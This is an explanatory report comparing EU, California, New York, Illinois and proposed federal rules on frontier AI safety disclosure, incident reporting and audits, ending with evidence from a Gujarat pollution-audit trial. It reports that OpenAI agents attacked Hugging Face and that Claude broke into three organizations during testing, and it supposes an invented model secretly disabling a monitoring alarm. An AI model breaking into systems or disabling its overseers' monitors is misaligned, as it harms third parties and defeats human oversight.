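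The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold for frontier models. *Article 55* (2024) requires developers of these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises foundation models.

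The act's definition of a serious incident includes one person's death or serious harm to one person's health, so a hallucination that killed a patient could be reportable. The developer would first have to learn of the death and connect it to the model, which may be difficult if the patient used another company's app.

#### The Code of Practice and outside evaluators

Developers can show they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Those that don't sign it must show they comply in some other way. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter.

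That chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Developers give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and they must always consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hallucination is not one of them, but an appendix includes a tendency to "hallucinate" among the model traits that developers should consider when they look for other systemic risks. This could matter if, for example, millions of people received the same false medical advice.

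The code requires both the developer's own staff and qualified independent evaluators to test a model before release. The developer can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or if the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards and any record of the model's reasoning.

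The second exception could become a loophole if few evaluators have the necessary skills, especially because a developer has some influence over who counts as qualified. The evaluators also test the model rather than the company, so they may never find out whether the company follows its own framework. Illinois requires an annual audit to check this.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Developers must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details.

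### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. A developer can also face a fine for giving the office false or incomplete information. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how the office appoints independent experts and gets access to a model.

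The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July amendment, left Article 53 unchanged but postponed the separate rules on high-risk AI systems, such as certain medical and recruitment tools, until December 2027 or later. It also extended the AI Office's exclusive supervision to most systems that a company builds on a foundation model from its own corporate group. Anyone can report a suspected breach involving such a system through a complaint tool that the Commission announced alongside its new powers.

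On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information, which included extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The questions covered security, monitoring of models after release and access for outside evaluators. The office also asked what developers had done about the evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital, a compliance firm.

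The first serious test concerns OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents in which Anthropic's Claude broke into three organizations during testing. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more details, including the number of incidents and where they had affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

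The companies could argue that the act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. The Commission's case is probably stronger for any model that was already on sale at the time than for an experimental one.

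The office's capacity is limited. Before its enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service. Brando Benifei, one of the members who steered the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, civil society groups say that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

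### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

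SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also happen in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
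- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude almost all hallucinations, even very harmful ones. If an engineer relied on a model's false reading and caused a blackout that killed 60 people, the harm would be large enough but would not fit any of the three categories.

#### The safety framework and the report for each model

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer must explain in the framework how it decides which capabilities would be dangerous, reduces the risks, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and manages risks from using models internally. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. SB 53 sets no limit on acceptable risk, so developers can set their own.

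Developers must also publish a transparency report by the day they release a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of one. Every report, including those from smaller frontier developers, must give the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' involvement. A developer could mention under restrictions that people should not rely on the model for medical advice, but it does not have to publish how often such advice is wrong.

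#### Incidents and false statements

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an authority such as the police within 24 hours. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries caused by a stolen model or a loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

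The reports are confidential, but from 2027 the emergency office will publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, which matters because an employee may be the only person able to contradict the company's account.

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework. A good-faith statement is lawful if it was reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer that breaks these rules, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty.

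The ban on false statements would not normally cover accuracy claims such as the hallucination rate that OpenAI changed twice on its GPT-6 Astra page, because that rate was not a statement about catastrophic risk. General consumer protection law, like the Texas law used against Pieces, is better suited to such claims.

### What New York changes

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began as a rather different bill. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she wrote that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments signed in March 2026 aligned most of it with SB 53. The main remaining differences are these:

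- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.
- The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.
- Large developers must register with that office.
- The maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones.

Pozza, Scott and White, lawyers at Wiley, say the 72-hour limit departs markedly from California's law. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days. A developer that discovered such an attack at the start would have to report it within about 12 hours of its end, probably before establishing the cause. California's law would allow about 12 more days. A regulator can do more with an early warning if the attack is still spreading, but the regulator will need a second report to understand what went wrong.

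### One model release under the three laws

Suppose a company called Larkspur, with annual revenue of €2 billion, releases a model called Lark in the EU, California and New York in February 2027. Training took 3 × 10^26 operations, so Lark is above every threshold. Larkspur has signed the Code of Practice. In the company's tests, Lark was good at finding security flaws and gave a wrong dose when answering 3% of questions about medicines.

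| Information about Lark | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of training data | Public | Public, under a separate law | Not required |
| Safety framework | AI Office; public summary only where necessary | Public | Public |
| Results of cyberattack tests | AI Office; public summary only where necessary | Public summary | Public summary |
| Involvement of outside evaluators | AI Office; public summary only where necessary | Public | Public |
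| Intended uses and restrictions | Regulators and business customers | Public | Public |
| Computing power used in training | Regulators, on request | Not required | Not required |
| Wrong-dose rate of 3% | Regulators, on request; arguably business customers | Not required | Not required |

Someone who wants to know about Lark's cyberattack capabilities would learn most from the American documents, although Larkspur can redact them to protect trade secrets or security. An app company worried about wrong doses would have to rely on EU law. A patient who uses Lark directly would not learn the 3% rate from any of the disclosures.

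In April, a hospital patient dies after an app built on Lark recommends ten times the correct dose. Once Larkspur reasonably suspects that its model was involved, it has up to 10 days under the Code of Practice to make a first report to the AI Office. It does not have to report the death to California or New York, because a wrong dose is not a critical safety incident under either state's law.

While working on Larkspur's own software in May, Lark secretly disables an alarm that the company uses to monitor it. Nobody is hurt. If the episode shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, Larkspur must report it within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Its duty to report under the AI Act is less clear, because a serious incident generally requires actual harm or a security breach. The code would still require Larkspur to update its report to the AI Office if the episode undermined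 its earlier conclusion that Lark was safe enough. None of these reports would automatically become public.

The maximum penalties also differ. The EU could fine Larkspur up to €60 million, 3% of its turnover. A single violation in California could cost it up to $1 million, roughly 0.05% of turnover.

### Evidence of compliance

Most of the large developers that have published safety frameworks did so before SB 53 required it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published theirs by 2024, and Anthropic added one specifically for SB 53 in December 2025. These frameworks show that companies can meet the duty to publish, but they do not prove that SB 53 has made models safer. The law mainly adds penalties for developers that break their published commitments.

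Whether a developer has complied with SB 53 can depend on how it worded its own framework, as an early dispute shows. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaching the law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as "high", and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and it acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Outsiders could hardly have made the accusation without the published framework, but a company that writes its own rules can also make them vague enough to defend itself against such accusations.

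#### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. The reported allegations concern inadequate safeguards and misleading statements about safety, and Xinhua's account of the claims does not mention SB 53. Bonta could still use a breach of SB 53 to support his case, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices.

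California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the Hugging Face hack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

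The attorney general has good reasons to use the older laws. SB 53 lets him seek penalties but doesn't expressly let him seek an order changing how a company tests its models. The attack also may not have been a critical safety incident, since no one was reported injured and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion. Bonta could try to show that the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but he would need to prove a materially greater catastrophic risk and address the exclusion for tests designed to provoke such behavior.

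The gap between 80 incidents and 27 does not by itself prove a breach of SB 53 either, because developers need to report only incidents that meet its definition, and they report them confidentially. To use the ban on false statements, Bonta would have to identify a statement about catastrophic risk or OpenAI's framework that the undisclosed incidents made misleading. The older law covers deception about safety more generally, but a court would have to count 400 violations by one defendant to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation.

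### Objections to compulsory disclosure

#### Trade secrets

Developers worry that disclosure will reveal to competitors how they build their models and to attackers where their safeguards are weak. All three laws make allowances for this. EU regulators must keep the technical documentation confidential. In California, a developer can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The attorney general, unlike readers, could therefore check later whether a redaction was justified.

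The objection is stronger against detailed disclosure of training data. xAI sued California over AB 2013, the separate law in the table, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend that law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its alleged trade secrets only in general terms. A developer that could identify a specific secret might have a stronger case. SB 53 is less vulnerable because it mainly requires disclosures about risk management and allows redactions.

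#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make companies speak. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Courts usually apply a much stricter test if the state makes a company express an opinion.

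In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California issued two rulings that help critics of SB 53. In X Corp. v. Bonta, the court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation, because the reports would reveal their opinions on controversial subjects. In NetChoice v. Bonta, it held that the state probably could not make online businesses assess the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content. A developer could argue that an assessment of whether its model might help someone build a weapon is also an opinion on a controversial subject.

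California can reply that SB 53 concerns the safety of the developer's own product and covers facts such as whether a model broke into a test network or whether an outside evaluator took part. The developer also chooses its own risk thresholds, so the state does not make it endorse an official view. In the xAI case, the judge saw AB 2013 as requiring information about datasets rather than opinions about them. That reasoning works well for the basic facts in SB 53's transparency reports but less well for the frameworks, in which companies have to explain how they judge future risks.

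A law requiring developers to publish hallucination rates would probably be easier to defend, because a rate is a number measured by a specified method and can correct a misleading impression of accuracy. The state would still have to choose the test carefully, since a developer could object to publishing a figure that it believes misrepresents its product.

#### Paperwork nobody reads

Few chatbot users will read a long safety framework, but the frameworks can still have an effect if specialists read them, as the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex shows. Journalists, employees and business customers can also compare a company's promises with its conduct. The EU's requests for information go further because a developer that answers falsely risks a fine.

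A more serious problem is that California can punish a company under SB 53 for breaking a specific promise but not for making a weak one. If one developer promises to delay any model that finds a new security flaw in a test network, another promises only to "consider appropriate measures", and both release such a model without delay, only the first has clearly broken the law. Companies therefore have a reason to make their frameworks vaguer over time. They must publish a justification for each material change, so outsiders can at least see when a company removes a commitment. A legislature could set minimum safeguards, but it would then have to decide which ones work and update them as models improve.

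## Illinois's annual audit requirement

Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. It became the first state to impose such a requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, usually called SB 315, on 6 July 2026. California and New York require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but neither state requires an outsider to check whether they do. The Illinois auditors will check whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework, but will not have to decide whether its models are safe or accurate.

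### When the duties begin

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 1 January 2027 as the date the law takes effect and adds that "certain obligations" start a year later. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, shows which ones. These duties begin on 1 January 2027:

- Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, naming their main owners and contacts.
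- They must also send the agency summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months.
- All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- Developers may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against whistleblowers.

The duties to publish and follow a safety framework, and to have it audited, begin on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

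Because both duties start on the same day, an auditor who began work immediately would have almost no record of compliance to examine. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### How the audit works

Illinois defines a large frontier developer as California does, including the $500 million revenue threshold. A well-funded developer with revenue below that threshold therefore does not need an audit, however capable its models are.

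Each developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The fee cannot depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The state does not approve auditors. The Act does not specify whether a large consulting contract would count as a financial interest, and it does not require developers to change auditors after a set number of years.

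The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. To protect secrets, the developer can forbid copying, restrict note-taking and make auditors read documents on its premises. These limits make leaks less likely but make it harder for auditors to document the evidence for their conclusions. The Act mentions only materials, so it does not expressly entitle auditors to interview staff or test a model.

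The auditor's main task is to decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The audit does not directly cover the duty to report safety incidents, because that duty is in Section 15.

The auditor must describe and explain any material deviation in the report, with any recommendations for improvement. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given senior staff the power to carry out its duties. The report must set out the methods, the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

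Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself, on much the same grounds as in California, and must normally describe what it removed. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer can redact that version too.

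A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish the report or breaks its own framework can face a penalty. The maximum is $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The developer does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The auditor has no duty to warn the state about an imminent danger, and the developer can bind the auditor to confidentiality.

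### How a weak framework could pass

The Act requires an audit of compliance, so the auditor will look at risks and safeguards mainly to see whether the developer handled them as it had promised. Some summaries make the audit sound more ambitious. For example, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits "examining model risks and mitigations".

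Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer from the previous section, and a competitor called Wren both test their models on ten simulated cyberattacks.

| | Larkspur | Wren |
|---|---|---|
| Framework treats a model as dangerous if it completes | 9 of 10 attacks | 3 of 10 attacks |
| Promised response to a dangerous model | Managers will consider further safeguards | No release until an outside team has failed to get around the safeguards |
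| Test result | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| What the developer does | Releases the model without further safeguards | Repairs a weakness the outside team found, then releases the model without a second test |
| Likely audit finding | Substantial compliance | Material deviation |

Larkspur gets the better report even though its model completes twice as many attacks as Wren's and has weaker safeguards. As under SB 53, the state could penalize Wren for breaking its promise but not Larkspur for promising so little. The auditor would also ignore the 3% of medicine questions that Larkspur's model answers with a wrong dose, because the framework only has to cover catastrophic risk.

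The Act does require a framework to address ten subjects, including how the developer defines dangerous capabilities and incorporates national and international standards. An auditor could report a framework that left one out. But Larkspur could meet this requirement by explaining that it had considered the standards and chosen a threshold of nine attacks.

Akerman, another law firm, compares this approach to American securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. The comparison is helpful, but customers would have to read both companies' frameworks to see why Larkspur's clean report means less than Wren's critical one.

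A compliance audit can still uncover things that outsiders cannot. In its suit, for example, California accuses OpenAI of publicly disclosing only some of the incidents in which it lost control of AI agents. An auditor with access to internal records could check the company's public statements against them and report a mismatch if those statements concerned catastrophic risk. An audit would have been less helpful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the wording of OpenAI's framework was ambiguous.

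Compliance is also easier for a new group of auditors to assess. Experts disagree about how many simulated attacks a model should be able to complete before a developer delays its release, but they should usually be able to agree on whether a developer ran a test it had promised.

### Who supported the bill and who opposed it

The state Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Both companies already had to publish frameworks in California, so the audit added a check on promises they had already made. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reported that Pritzker said Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests". Skadden notes that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers.

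Three technology trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. They argued that an audit requirement was premature, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. New York's legislature originally included a similar requirement in the RAISE Act but dropped it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry.

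#### Too few auditors and no settled standards

NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) makes the most detailed case against the audit. NetChoice says that there are no recognized standards, certification or licensing for auditing frontier model safety, and that the Act does not create any. It argues that developers would therefore have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits" or risk a penalty.

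Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, support the law but agree that the profession it needs does not exist yet. They consider three kinds of candidates:

- Large accounting firms know how to check an organization against a stated set of controls, but they still have to build expertise in frontier models into their methods.
- AI evaluation labs have that expertise, but they test models rather than certify compliance, and many have research relationships with developers.
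- Standards bodies write methods but do not act as auditors.

Malackowski and Malackowski say the Act forbids the evaluation labs' research relationships. This seems too strong, since the Act bars only financial interests, and an unpaid research project might not create one. They also founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

The NYU Stern Center replies to the trade groups that the 2028 start date gives developers and auditors enough time to prepare. This is reasonable for staffing, particularly because only a handful of companies are likely to need an audit at first. It is less convincing for standards, because the Act does not require anyone to write them. If Wren ran a safety test two weeks late, one auditor might excuse the delay while another might call it a material deviation, and customers could not then compare the two reports.

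Some of NetChoice's other objections do not apply to the enacted law. NetChoice complained that auditors could not tell when a catastrophic risk was "unreasonable", but the final text does not include that test. It also warned that compliance costs would hurt startups, but startups with less than $500 million in revenue do not need an audit.

#### Dependence on the client and leaks

An auditor who criticizes a developer may lose next year's contract, and there will be few other clients to turn to. The ban on fees that depend on the result does not remove this pressure, because the developer can pay the full fee and then hire someone more lenient. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, covered in the next section, tested a way to reduce this pressure.

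Developers have to show outsiders documents that competitors or attackers would like to see. The Act allows security restrictions and redactions, and it exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers that reach the state from public records requests. These protections deal with the main risk reasonably well, but a developer could still use them to hide embarrassing findings, since readers see only its description of what it removed.

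### Proposals for better audits

NetChoice asked Illinois to remove the audit requirement or first commission a study of whether qualified auditors and standards could realistically emerge. Waiting would avoid poor early audits but also remove much of the incentive to develop the profession, because few firms train auditors when audits aren't required.

Malackowski and Malackowski draw the opposite lesson from history. They want AI auditors to have institutions like those for product testing and financial auditing, including accreditation, peer review and ways to hold an auditor responsible for bad judgment. An insurance investigator founded Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products when faulty ones were causing fires. After the 1929 crash, the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 built an auditing profession with rules on independence and methods.

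The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes audits of frontier developers, proposes graded levels of assurance. An auditor who spent two weeks reading selected documents could claim only a low level, while one with continuing access to staff, records and models could claim a higher one. Under the Illinois Act, both could report substantial compliance, and readers would have to study the section on methods to tell the audits apart. Grades would make the difference obvious, but they would not strengthen a weak framework or stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor.

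#### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses licensing. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July. One of its two levels of outside scrutiny is an annual compliance audit for large developers, much like the one in Illinois, though the federal government would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. The bill defines large developers as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. It would cover some well-funded companies whose revenue is too low for them to need an audit in Illinois.

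Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate, so Larkspur could no longer rely on its nine-attack threshold if it were large enough to be covered.

To get a license, an organization would have to show the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan explaining its tests, methods and staff qualifications. It would lose the license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer failed to carry out. Verifiers would therefore have a reason to report problems, which counteracts the pressure to please clients. But this incentive depends on the department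 discovering the inadequate safeguards, which might happen only after an accident.

The verifier's task would also be much harder than a compliance audit. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion and could cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, which makes the expected loss $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 1 in 50, which makes it $200 billion. No current test can reliably distinguish these probabilities for an event that has never happened, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

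Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the bill the most promising proposal so far because verifiers could update their methods without Congress writing technical standards into law. That flexibility is valuable when models change every few months, but it gives the officials who issue licenses a great deal of influence over what counts as safe.

### The threat of federal preemption

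The federal FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override, SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It would bar states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. It would preserve laws of general application, so defamation suits over hallucinations and consumer protection cases like the one against Pieces could presumably continue.

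Supporters want one set of national rules. Democratic congressman Scott Peters, quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, contrasts the bill with a "fifty-state patchwork". In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to the preemption clause and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Some conservatives also dislike preemption, which Republican congressman Chip Roy called a "non-starter" in June, when the bill was still a discussion draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

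Illinois can already let developers comply with a federal law instead of its own if the federal requirements for audits and incident reports are at least as strict. This could avoid duplicate audits without preemption. It weakens the argument that state laws create a patchwork of rules, although developers could still face different rules in states without a similar provision.

#### Anthropic's draft

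On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk, a wider task than the Illinois audit. They would have to register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

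Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, warns that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The same criticism applies to Illinois, which does not license evaluators, but Illinois could add licensing later and other states could adopt stricter rules. Anthropic's draft federal bill would preempt the state laws and deny the Commerce Department any power to set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could correct the problem. Nat Purser of AVERI argues that a federal law that replaces state safety laws should at least be able to evolve.

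The two federal proposals also differ on how to stop a dangerous model.

| | Illinois Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the developer | Auditor without a license | Compliance auditor; also a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Registered evaluator without a license |
| Does that person judge risk as well as compliance? | No | The verifier does | Yes |
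| Duty to report an imminent catastrophic risk | None for auditors | Verifiers, within 72 hours | Evaluators, within 72 hours |
| Stopping a dangerous model | No express power | Commerce Department can issue an order, which courts can review | Commerce Department must persuade a federal court first |

Under Anthropic's draft, the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He also thinks the draft would make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law.

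Requiring a court order does make it harder for an administration to use safety powers against a company it dislikes. Hashim believes fear of such misuse shaped the draft, because the administration has targeted Anthropic before. The FRONTIER Act addresses the same danger by limiting emergency orders to 45 or 90 days and letting developers challenge them in court. That seems a better balance for an imminent catastrophe, because the model would stay offline during the challenge.

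Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

Neither proposal was close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none of those bills had reached the House floor, and the FRONTIER Act appears not to have received a vote by early December. Unless Congress acts or a court intervenes, developers will have to file their first disclosure statements in Illinois in January 2027 and hire auditors a year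 later.

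## What earlier audit mandates achieved: Gujarat, New York City and the Digital Services Act

Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. Similar rules have applied to factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, employers in New York City and the largest online platforms in the European Union. The Gujarat evidence is by far the strongest, because researchers ran a randomized trial there. The evidence from New York and the EU has no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how employers or platforms would have behaved without the audits.

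### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced a yearly environmental audit for heavily polluting plants. An audit firm visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict because audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

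In Gujarat, the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

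#### The reform

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of them in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010. It differed from the ordinary one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
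- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Checking only one reading in five can still deter auditors from inventing readings. If the checkers choose readings independently, the probability that they repeat at least one of n invented readings is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% for one invented reading and 89% for ten. A single mismatch is weak evidence that a reading was invented, because a plant's pollution varies from day to day, so the bonus formula averaged the differences over several pollutants.

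#### What changed

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants in the ordinary system, without warning the plants' auditors. The table gives approximate results for eight pollutants, calculated from the study's estimates.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
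| Difference, which indicates false reporting | 29 points | 5 points |

Auditors in the ordinary system seem to have invented figures that would pass without attracting attention. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time. They reported higher pollution at plants in the reformed system, so the reform made the same firms report more honestly rather than just attracting honest auditors.

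About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The size of this effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system influence it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

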